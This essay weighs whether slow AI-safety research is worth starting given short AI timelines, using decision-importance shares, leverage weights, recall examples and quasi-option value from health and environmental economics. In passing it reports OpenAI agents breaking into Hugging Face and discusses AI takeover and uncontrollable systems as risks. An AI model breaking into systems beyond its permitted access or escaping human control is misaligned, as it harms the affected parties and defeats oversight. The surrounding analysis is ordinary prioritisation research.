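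Christiano also explains why a mistake might be permanent. People would have very little chance of controlling such systems or competing with them. A company that noticed the danger and held a model back might not be able to contain it, because security at the leading laboratories is weak enough that someone could steal the model or the methods for building it. He also doubts that the laboratories' risk assessments would reveal the problem in time. This is the best support I can give for the premise that nobody could undo the early decisions, but it depends on how AI systems behave once they are that capable, which nobody has yet observed.

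If research can no longer influence the important decisions once superintelligence arrives, and the chance of its arrival stays at 1 in 3 every year, a study in use after one year keeps 67% of its value. A three-year study keeps 30% and a five-year study keeps 13%. The chance would presumably rise over time, so the real losses could be larger. Even so, at these rates a three-year study is a better choice than a one-year study if it would be worth more than 2.25 times as much when delivered in time.

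The deadline for decisions may also differ from the date when AI reaches some level of ability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz separates the arrival of capabilities from a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. He gives nearly even odds that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, but thinks humanity is unlikely to pass the point of no return that year, though it realistically could. A funder who treated the arrival of a capability as the deadline would cancel some studies that still had time to be useful.

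Few people seem to have reorganised their work around these dates. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, complains that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. In the same month, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced STABL, a new non-profit research organisation whose founders expect social transformation to be limited more by how slowly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. If they are right, many important decisions will come well after the capabilities arrive.

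### Problems that may take longer than a decade

Michael Dickens's *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without such early dates, assuming only that transformative AI arrives within the next decade. He lists eight dangers that would remain even if developers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They include misuse, permanent mass unemployment, mistreatment of AI systems and serious moral error.

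Dickens objects that people who write research agendas on these problems usually assume research is the way to solve them. Researchers can't tell how much progress they are making or how much work is left. He can think of similar philosophical problems on which people have made very little progress in 300 years, and he expects no meaningful progress on these problems in the next ten years.

He adds that the future could be catastrophic if people get even one of these problems wrong, while most research addresses only one. Suppose there are eight problems, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved in time, and that failing at any one ruins everything. The chance of success is then 0.4%. Research that raises the chance of solving one problem to 60% raises the overall chance to only 0.5%, whereas raising all eight to 60% would bring it to 1.7%. But if each unsolved problem does a separate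 amount of harm, solving one is valuable whatever happens to the other seven. Dickens's argument is much stronger if a single failure would ruin everything, and he doesn't show that it would.

He also sets the standard for research too high, because a finding has value if it improves a choice, even when the underlying problem remains unsolved. Research on whether AI systems can suffer might persuade a company to change how it trains them long before philosophers agree on what suffering is. The comparison with 300 years of philosophy also fits moral error better than mass unemployment, for which governments already have partial remedies.

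Dickens considers four alternatives to direct research and prefers a pause in frontier AI development. He admits that a pause may be unachievable, and that it might not help, because most people care little about subjects such as AI welfare. Another option is to build human-level AI and use it to work on the problems before anyone builds superintelligence. One commenter found it hard to see why such AI would fail at problems that humans could solve. Dickens expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so it may improve itself to superintelligence before it has done the philosophy. It is also hard to train AI to do philosophy better than the best humans, because nobody knows how to grade the results. He notes that experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate but may not be able to tell whether Kant is better than Hume.

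### Handing unfinished work to AI

Vladimir Nesov is more hopeful about automated research, and he uses it to defend slow projects. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), he argues that people could direct future AI researchers to continue an unfinished line of work. Without that earlier work, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study. He is thinking of fields such as agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, which might take humans decades to make practical. If he is right, such a project only has to be clear enough to hand over by the deadline, even if it is still years from completion.

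Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied that short timelines probably still reduce the usefulness of this work by a factor of 10. Theory also takes time away from testing existing systems and working on policy, and it may be wrong, in which case handing it to AI could entrench the mistake. He suspects that researchers who have invested in theory find Nesov's argument attractive because it justifies what they already do. Segerie did not calculate the factor of 10, but even with that reduction, handing slow research to AI could greatly increase its value. If the median wait for the decision is 2 years, and the chance that it comes in any given year is constant, a project needing another 20 years of human work would keep only about a thousandth of its value. If handing it to AI preserves a tenth, the handover makes the project about 100 times as valuable. Segerie could still be right that the time would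 be better spent elsewhere.

Someone also has to choose to continue the work. A commenter on Nesov's post argued that AI agents will pursue a line of research only if a laboratory's leaders choose it, or let the agents choose and they pick it. Work that the leaders don't respect could go to waste. Another commenter replied that no laboratory has a lasting lead, so outsiders will be able to direct nearly equivalent models. Others doubted this, because laboratories might keep their best models private or reserve most of their computing power for their own research.

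Events at Anthropic give the doubters some support. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that the models behind the company's recent acceleration were unreleased. Employees using the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates are informal, but they suggest that a few months' difference in access could matter a great deal to an outsider trying to finish a theory.

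The handover might also have to happen very quickly. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) describes a fallback plan in case there is no global pause, in which the leading safety-minded companies would stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead, perhaps two or six months, to research alignment with very advanced AI. That would be a natural time for the AI to take over unfinished human work. But David Demitri Africa tentatively estimates that well-defined theoretical work may be automated 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning, and that delay could use up the entire lead. He based this estimate on benchmark scores that newer models have since passed, so the delay may now be shorter.

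If Nesov is right, slow theoretical work has some value even if the deadline is close, but only if researchers prepare for the handover. They would need to write down the open questions, the reasons for pursuing them, and how someone could check an answer. They would also need to convince the people who will control the AI researchers that the work is worth continuing. A researcher who plans to explain everything in a final report five years from now would get little of this benefit.

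### What to do if the argument is sound

Someone who accepts all four premises should look for research or direct action that can change a decision before the deadline. For nontechnical people, Jurkovic recommends pressing laboratories to slow down or pause, and lobbying California's government to require it. He recommends lobbying the federal government only if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For outside technical researchers, he favours measuring AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power, and investigating incidents from inside the companies, because this research can produce results soon.

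METR's 11-week study of Anthropic shows how quickly such work can reach people who are trying to influence the laboratories. Preparations began earlier in the year, METR published its report on 5 November, and by 13 November Jurkovic was using the findings to argue for a pause. However, it is harder to change a company's plans than an advocate's mind.

Political action can be late too. A three-year campaign to pass a law misses a two-year deadline, just like a three-year study, and a campaign for the wrong law may do harm. People also differ in what they can do well. One researcher who commented on Dickens's essay wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, but he could see how his research might help prevent AI from concentrating power. If he is right about his abilities, he should probably look for a faster research project before he turns to campaigning.

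The other response is to slow or pause AI development to give research more time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland does not think that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement to slow development for many years.

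A long pause in AI development would restore the value of slow research. Suppose a five-year study will be useless if development continues at full speed, but would report in time if governments agreed to a long pause. If there is a 20% chance of such an agreement, the study keeps 20% of the EVSI it would have if the pause were certain. Campaigners for a pause therefore have a reason to want some slow studies to start now, because a pause will be worth more if researchers are ready to use it.

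## The case that the important decisions are spread over many years

The argument against slow research depends on there being a date after which few important decisions remain open. Trevor Levin, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks people should stop looking for a single date. In *Timelines to what?* (2026), he argues that AI forecasts should focus on when people can shape AI's effects rather than on what AI can do. He would forecast when people will make the most important decisions, which he expects to be spread over many years.

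In his view, people have probably made some of those decisions already. They will make others shortly before or after someone develops AI that could threaten human survival. If humanity survives that period, it will still have to decide how to use very capable AI to improve, protect or expand civilisation.

### Levin's calculation

Levin starts with decision importance, the share of AI's long-run effect that depends on decisions people make in a given period. He takes his figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who endorsed roughly these shares in conversation. He then multiplies each share by leverage, which is how much a given effort changes outcomes if AI arrives at a given time, and rescales the products so they add up to 100%.

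| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

Someone can expect very capable AI soon and still think that most of the important decisions are years away, as Greenblatt does. Levin reads Greenblatt's forecast as a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031. Yet Greenblatt assigns 60% of decision importance to the years after 2032.

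Levin's own example is a person who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, when it would stop mattering. If they treat the end of 2033 as a deadline, they have seven years of work without the degree or five years with it. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, the two plans are equally good. If they count decision importance instead, they can work on 60% of it without the degree or 45% with it, and 45 × 1.4 = 63, so the degree is slightly better. After the leverage adjustment, the score is 87 without the degree and 61 with it, and they should start work at once. (The scores of 63, 87 and 61 are arithmetic from his percentages.)

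By the same method, a research finding that is usable only from 2029 misses every decision in the first period. It keeps 85% of the total weight by decision importance alone, and 56% after the leverage adjustment. These figures and the others in the next table are calculated from Levin's numbers, and they assume that the finding would be equally useful in every period.

| Usable from the start of | Weight kept, importance only | Weight kept after leverage | Times as valuable it must be to match a finding usable now, after leverage |
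|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 85% | 56% | 1.8 |
| 2033 | 60% | 32% | 3.1 |
| 2037 | 40% | 13% | 7.8 |

In the release-or-hold example, perfect information was worth about 2.1 times as much as the crude test. Based on decision importance alone, a test in 2033 would need to be worth 1.7 times as much as the crude test to match having the crude test now, so a perfect test in 2033 would be better. After the leverage adjustment, it would need to be worth 3.1 times as much, which is more than even a perfect test could provide.

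The result therefore depends heavily on the leverage weights, which are the weakest part of the calculation. Levin says they may be totally wrong. He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey. A finding usable from 2029 would keep 66% of its value if the weight for the years before 2029 were 2 instead of 3, and 44% if it were 5.

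The weights also don't match the shares he multiplies them by, because the weights depend on whether AI arrives early or late, while the shares depend on when people make decisions. If AI automates its own development in 2028, many of the decisions that follow will fall in 2029 or 2030, and work that prepares for them should presumably get the higher weight too. If 10 of the 25 percentage points in 2029–2032 belong to scenarios like this and we triple them as well, a finding usable from 2029 keeps 64% of its value instead of 56%.

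### Planning for the whole range of dates

Levin credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the advice to plan around a distribution of possible dates. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord argues that most people should have broad AI timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and many forecasters with short or long timelines give wide ranges themselves. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

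He makes the point with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential term:

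| When the AI arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. If findings are useful only before this kind of AI arrives, then on these figures a finding that becomes usable in January 2029 keeps 72% of its value, and one that becomes usable in January 2033 keeps 37%. The AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo belongs, has since moved its dates earlier, so on his current figures slow research would presumably keep less of its value.

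After Ord published *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, he thought AI was too close for him to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including finding a publisher and the year or more readers need after it comes out. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book would keep 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. That is slightly more than the 75% the halving rule gives for a median of 12 years, because he thinks transformative AI is less likely in the next few years than a constant yearly chance would imply.

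The calculation assumes that the book would be worthless if transformative AI came first. If Greenblatt is right that many important decisions will come after AI automates its own development, the loss would be less than 20%. But Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk of being late.

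Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He reasons that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose a good deal of value and still come first. He mentions two slow projects that grew. Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organisation he launched with Will MacAskill in 2009, has since been joined by more than 10,000 people. AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to establish as a field ten years ago, now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that slow projects can grow enormously, but Ord chose them because they succeeded. A fair estimate of a new slow project's value would also have to count the organisations and fields that never grew.

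### When it is better to start later

If many important decisions are still years away, a finding that arrives late can be valuable, but that alone isn't a reason to start the research now. Someone facing a decision in 2035 could begin a two-year study in 2032, when they will know much more about the AI systems involved.

Ord himself made this point twelve years earlier in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), written for the Global Priorities Project. He called the problem nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. Someone who starts early may work on the wrong risk or choose the wrong approach. Others might have done the same work anyway, or done it more easily later with better tools. In a survey of AI experts from around that time, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level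 AI was 2040. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on specific dangers was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

He favoured other kinds of early work, such as checking whether people were working on the right problems, improving their skills, or recruiting others who would do more work later. Some early research could also be worthwhile because it helps with these tasks, for example by showing whether a risk is credible. A slow study today might be justified in the same way if its early results will help determine which problems hundreds of other researchers work on.

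Ord's main reason for starting specific research early was serial depth, meaning that some work has many stages that must be done in order, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Extra staff help with such work only up to a point. Ord was less certain of this reason than of the others, and the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years early.

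Some AI research takes years no matter how many people work on it. For example, a study of how children develop over eight years of using AI companions has to start by 2027 to inform a decision in 2035. A study that a larger team could finish in one year can start later, and will probably be better for it. The spread of decisions over time is therefore a good reason to start slow research now only if that research can't be done quickly later.

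Conditions may also change before people use the findings. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares AI that arrives in 2028 with AI that arrives in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and the leading companies and main technologies would be much the same. By 2035 all of these could be different. China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have changed what the public wants from AI regulation. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. He advises people who take late scenarios seriously to rely less on the details of today's world.

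Levin thinks this is a particular problem for research. A master's degree is useful in many possible futures, so a student who guesses wrong about AI timelines can still use it. Research aimed at later scenarios, however, has to speculate about how people will be developing AI in conditions that might be very different from today's. This objection is much stronger for some topics than others. A five-year study of how one company's current models behave under pressure could be obsolete before it is finished, but that is less likely for a history of how governments have enforced limits on dangerous technologies.

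### Why early scenarios might deserve more effort

Greenblatt, whose estimates Levin used, replied to Ord's essay on the forum LessWrong. He agreed with much of it but thought most people working on AI risk should still focus on short timelines. He thought early scenarios get less work, are easier to plan for because less will have changed, and are more dangerous. He also thought most safety work achieves more when the danger is greater. For example, a project that removes a tenth of the danger lowers a 50% risk by 5 percentage points but a 5% risk by only half a point.

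He added that people think better about close, concrete problems, and that work for early scenarios usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while the reverse is less often true. If he is right, someone who wrongly prepares for an early date loses relatively little. One reader objected that preparing for short timelines can do harm. AI companies justify building more powerful systems by saying that such systems are coming soon anyway and that a careful company should be at the front.

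Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a mathematical version of the argument from neglect in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He asked how to divide safety work between AI that arrives within 20 years and AI that arrives in the five decades after that. Because nobody knew how hard the problem was, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, he assumed that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra researcher then does ten times as much good on a problem that will receive 100 researcher-years in total as on one that will receive 1,000.

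Write *S* for the problem if AI comes soon and *L* for the problem if it comes later. Let *p* be the probability of facing each problem, *n* the relevance of today's work to it, and *r* the total work it will receive before people need a solution. The value *v* of a little extra work on one problem compared with the other is

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

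Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the later one, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

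He then tried a model in which work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in all the work ever done on a problem remains a 1% increase however much the field grows. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received 3 times as much. That made work on the early problem 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on the later one, so the later work was still about 1.5 times as valuable. A study that other researchers will build on is closer to this second model, and a test of one AI model before its release is closer to the first.

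Cotton-Barratt's colleagues disagreed widely. Their estimates, put into the first model, make early work worth anywhere from about an eighth as much as later work (with the lowest) to about 150 times as much (with the highest). He acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. Still, his basic argument has held up well. He counted anything up to 2035 as "soon", and several of the forecasts that people now take seriously fall before that date. If those forecasts are right, the unlikely scenario that only a few people prepared for in 2015 will happen.

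Later scenarios could also end up neglected. Ord warns that if many years pass without transformative AI, the public may decide that the people who worried about it were wrong. Researchers in 2040 might then have less money and influence than researchers do today. The weight of 1/3 that Levin gives to the years after 2036 is based on the assumption that this won't happen.

Which arrival dates people should plan for can also depend on how dangerous they think AI is. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney points out that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AI, and should concentrate on that. Late scenarios should matter more to someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, because they may see a realistic chance of survival only if AI comes late. Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early dates slightly stronger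 overall, and tentatively suggests planning for AI to arrive at the 30th percentile of one's forecast. He admits that this is very simplistic and that in theory people should weigh their effect across all possible dates.

### Why researchers and funders may need different weights

Levin uses one set of leverage weights for everybody. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that the weights depend on the problem and on whether someone is contributing work or money. They consider three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

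They calculate the value of two kinds of work. The value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by how good the future would be without one. The value of improving the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup that uses AI, is the improvement multiplied by the probability that there is no takeover. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point therefore achieves more if the surviving civilisation would go well.

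To estimate how well it would go, they assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one. Each then multiplies four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values hold power, and that society does not go badly wrong in examining those values or reconciling them with other people's.

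| Estimated value of the future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which does not change the order.) Both rate 2035 highest. They think very early AI makes it more likely that a few people will seize power, and late AI gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence over the future.

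A person should focus on 2027 instead of 2035 if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more in the 2027 scenario, according to Taylor's figures, or 54% more, according to MacAskill's. This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. MacAskill and Taylor think it is plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could make that much more difference in the 2027 scenario, because skilled people would be scarce if AI came that soon.

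MacAskill and Taylor reach the opposite conclusion for funders. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027, since new organisations need time to hire and train people. With more time, funders could increase their spending gradually, and might eventually pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research under human control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that funders trying to prevent a takeover should concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035.

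A five-year research programme needs money and people. The money may be more useful in later scenarios, but hiring experienced researchers who could be doing urgent work takes them away from the scenario in which they have the most influence. Recruiting and training newcomers avoids much of this problem but makes the programme slower.

MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour scenarios around 2045 for work on improving the future in other ways, because they think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives late. Greenblatt found this the most persuasive objection to his view but did not accept it. If they are right, Levin's weights should favour later scenarios instead for research on topics like the concentration of power. For example, with invented weights of 1/2, 1, 1 and 2, a finding usable only from 2029 would keep 94% of its value.

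MacAskill and Taylor describe their paper as a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They had expected the future to look better the later AI arrived, but changed their minds after considering China's influence. They say they might easily have rated the earliest scenario highest if they had made the estimates on a different day. The figures are therefore poor evidence for choosing 2035 over 2027. The distinction between researchers and funders is more reliable because it depends mainly on how long it takes to spend money well.

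### Evidence that would change the weights

New evidence about AI capabilities can quickly change the shares of decision importance. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt (2026) raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, and warned that his guesses were unstable. Suppose the share of decision importance before 2029 similarly doubled, from 15% to 30%, and the other shares shrank in proportion. With Levin's leverage weights, a finding usable from 2029 would then keep 35% of its value instead of 56%.

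However, a change in the forecast for AI need not change the importance of decisions by the same amount. That depends on how long people can still affect the outcome after AI starts to automate its own development. If AI then improves slowly, governments and companies could keep making important decisions for many years. If it improves within months to the point where nobody can control it, most of the important decisions would be made in the years just before. METR's report of a speed-up at Anthropic is some evidence for the faster case, and more measurements of this kind would help settle the question.

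The field's growth is useful evidence about neglect. MacAskill and Taylor say that the effective altruism community, from which much AI safety work has come, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If a field has long grown at 25% a year, the total work ever done in it triples in about five years. By Cotton-Barratt's first model, this would justify giving early scenarios about three times the weight of those five years later, which is close to Levin's figure. At 10% a year, the total takes more than eleven years to triple, so the weight should be smaller. The total would also have to include work by governments and companies, which might grow much faster.

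How people already divide their efforts also matters. Ord thinks that professionals working on AI risk already favour early scenarios strongly, perhaps too strongly. Levin is not sure that their current allocation differs much from the one his adjusted weights imply. Michael Dickens replied to Ord that almost no reports on the problems that would remain after alignment discuss how to solve them if AI came soon. Delaney suggests measuring how much of the field's effort goes to each timeline. If most of it already goes to scenarios before 2029, the next researcher may do more good by preparing for 2035, even if Levin's weights are correct.

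To gather evidence about nearsightedness, someone could take the AI safety agendas of 2014 to 2016, when nobody had yet built a large language model, and count how many of their findings laboratories or governments now use. If very few are in use, today's research for 2036 should get a low weight. Repeating Coefficient Giving's survey with the question that Levin needed to ask would be even easier. Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2015 that better estimates might be easy to get because hardly anyone had tried to make them.

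## The case that late information keeps value when decisions can be revised

The argument against slow research also depends on early decisions being irreversible. If people can reverse a decision, a late result may still be valuable to them, and the less they lose by reversing it, the more valuable the result is. A laboratory can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, a health service can stop paying for a drug, and a parliament can amend a law, though each usually loses something by having chosen wrongly first.

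### Recalling a released model

In the release-or-hold example, releasing a safe model is worth +10, releasing an unsafe one is worth −30, and the model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Suppose the laboratory can now recall the model, and that recalling an unsafe one cuts the total loss from 30 to 12. The 12 covers refunds, lost customers and any harm done before the recall.

If the laboratory releases the model and then learns for certain whether it is safe, it will keep a safe model on the market and recall an unsafe one. It can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, compared with 2 if it never finds out, so the late result is worth 3.6. The same result would have been worth 6 before the release. It therefore loses 40% of its value by arriving late, and would lose all of it if the laboratory could not recall the model.

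Waiting for the result before releasing the model is worth 8, minus any loss from the delay, such as customers who go to a rival or benefits that users go without. Waiting is therefore better than releasing with the option to recall only if that loss is less than 8 − 5.6 = 2.4. This is the 20% chance of an unsafe model multiplied by the loss of 12 that a recall cannot prevent. If nobody could recall the model, waiting would be better whenever the loss from the delay was below 6.

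A test that makes mistakes loses more of its value when it arrives late. Out of 100 models, the test described earlier, which catches 90% of unsafe ones, flagged 18 unsafe and 8 safe. Suppose that recalling a safe model leaves the laboratory with 0, as if it had never released the model. If the laboratory recalls every flagged model, it saves 18 on each unsafe one and gives up 10 on each safe one. The late test is therefore worth (18 × 18 − 8 × 10) / 100 = 2.44, compared with 4.6 before the release.

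If a recall could only reduce the loss from 30 to 26, a late result from this test would be worth nothing. The laboratory would lose more by recalling safe models than it would save by recalling unsafe ones, so it should ignore a flag. A late result from a perfect test would still be worth 0.8.

### The rule for late results

For any decision that someone has already made, the value of a late result is

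$$V_{\text{late}} = E_z\left[\max\left(0,\; G(z) - R(z)\right)\right]$$

Here *G*(*z*) is how much more the decision maker would expect to have, given the result *z*, if they had chosen the best alternative from the start. *R*(*z*) is the expected loss from switching to that alternative now instead of having chosen it at first, including harm already done. A late result is therefore worth *G*(*z*) − *R*(*z*) when that difference is positive, and nothing otherwise, because the decision maker then keeps the original choice.

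In the recall example, a perfect result has a 20% chance of showing that the model is unsafe. In that case, switching gains 30 minus the reversal cost of 12, so the result is worth 0.2 × (30 − 12) = 3.6. If the reversal cost were zero, the result would be worth 6, its full value before the choice.

*The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) points out that reversal costs reduce the value of late information in two ways. They make reversing a decision less likely to be worthwhile, and they reduce the gain when it is.

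| Fault found | Chance | Gain from repeal if it is free | Gain if repeal costs 6 | Gain if repeal costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 4 | 0 (keep the law) | 0 (keep the law) |
| Medium | 10% | 10 | 4 | 0 (keep the law) |
| Large | 5% | 40 | 34 | 28 |
| Value of the study | | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The chance that the study leads to repeal falls from 35% to 15% and then to 5%. When repeal is free, the large fault accounts for about half the study's value, and when repeal costs 12, it accounts for all of it. Researchers who expect to report after a decision should therefore design their study to detect large mistakes, even if it misses small ones.

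### Whether to wait or go ahead

When a new treatment looks worthwhile but the evidence is thin, a health service can adopt it without more evidence, adopt it and run a trial, or delay it and run a trial. Eckermann and Willan (2007) compare these options in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (health technology assessment, the process of deciding which treatments to pay for). A trial is worth less after adoption because reversing the adoption is costly, but a delay leaves patients without a treatment that probably works.

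If adopting a treatment is irreversible, waiting for the trial is better than adopting immediately when the trial's expected value of sample information (EVSI) exceeds its full cost, including what patients lose by waiting. If the service can reverse its decision, it may be best to adopt the treatment and run the trial afterwards.

The best option also depends on how promising the treatment looks. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes an earlier model in which a firm adopts a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below a lower one, and gathers information in between. A laboratory that can recall its models can also release first and test afterwards. The next table applies this to the release example with the 90% test, assuming the test is free apart from any delay.

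| Best plan | Chance that the model is unsafe, if delay costs 1 | Chance that the model is unsafe, if delay costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | Below 6% | Below 6% |
| Release, then test | 6–9% | 6–28% |
| Test, then decide | 9–67% | 28–50% |
| Hold without testing | Above 67% | Above 50% |

At the original 20%, the laboratory should test first if the loss from delay is 1 and release first if it is 3. When that loss is small, releasing first and relying on late information makes sense only in a narrow range.

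A decision that looks reversible may also involve money that nobody can get back. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* gives the example of a treatment with high initial costs that only later health benefits can offset. If the health service stops the treatment early, it loses many of those benefits and cannot recover the costs. Claxton et al. (2012), in a report commissioned by the British government, conclude that large irrecoverable costs can justify restricting a treatment to use in research even when it is expected to be good value.

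Going ahead can also make the research harder to do. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* warns that approving a treatment may hurt the chances of collecting more data, presumably because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial. If every school adopts an AI tutor at once, researchers will have no comparable schools without one. The late result in the recall example would be worth 3.6 only if someone can still produce it.

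### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists studied irreversible choices in detail in the 1970s, while trying to decide how much wild land to develop. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits makes development look better than it is, because it ignores what people could learn by waiting. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The value of information gained by postponing an irreversible step is now called quasi-option value.

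Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example with two periods. A project costs 1 and cannot be undone once started. It will bring benefits of either 4 or 0, with equal probability, so starting it now is worth 2 − 1 = 1 on average. By the second period, everyone will know which. Someone who waits can then start the project only if it will succeed, but a project started later is worth less because its costs and benefits come later.

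| | Later values count for 90% | Later values count for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Wait and learn | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's option value | 0.35 | 0 |

The quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it. In the first column it is 1.35 − 0.90 = 0.45, and waiting is best. In the second column it is 0.30, but starting now is better. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this point in *Quasi-Option Value* in reply to a critic, and noted that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that people should always avoid irreversible actions.

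Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined a different option value in their 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*. It is the value of the best plan when someone can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. This is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35 in the first column and 0 in the second, where the option to wait is not worth using. Traeger recommends this measure for deciding whether to wait, since any positive value means that waiting is better. Quasi-option value better shows how much of the benefit of waiting comes from learning. To use it as a decision rule, one has to add the value of being able to start the project later even without learning anything, and compare the total with the value of starting now.

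In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) showed that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the ordinary value of information. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain that this is because quasi-option value is calculated as if the person waits whether or not they will learn anything. In Traeger's example, someone who expected to learn nothing would start now and get 1. The ordinary value of information is therefore 0.35 in the first column and 0 in the second, less than the quasi-option value in both.

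Quasi-option value can also be calculated from the mistakes someone would want to undo. For an all-or-nothing choice that would go ahead without further information, Graham-Tomasi (1985) shows in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* that the required correction is the expected loss in cases where the decision maker would reverse the choice if they could. Traeger's project fails half the time, and its owner would then want to recover the 1 they spent. The expected loss is therefore 0.5, which becomes 0.45 when counted at 90%, as in the table.

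For the laboratory, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 30 = 6 if nobody can recall the model. If a recall can save 18 of the 30, the part nobody can undo is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, which equals the largest loss from delay that was worth accepting. Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the same rule for businesses, which should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

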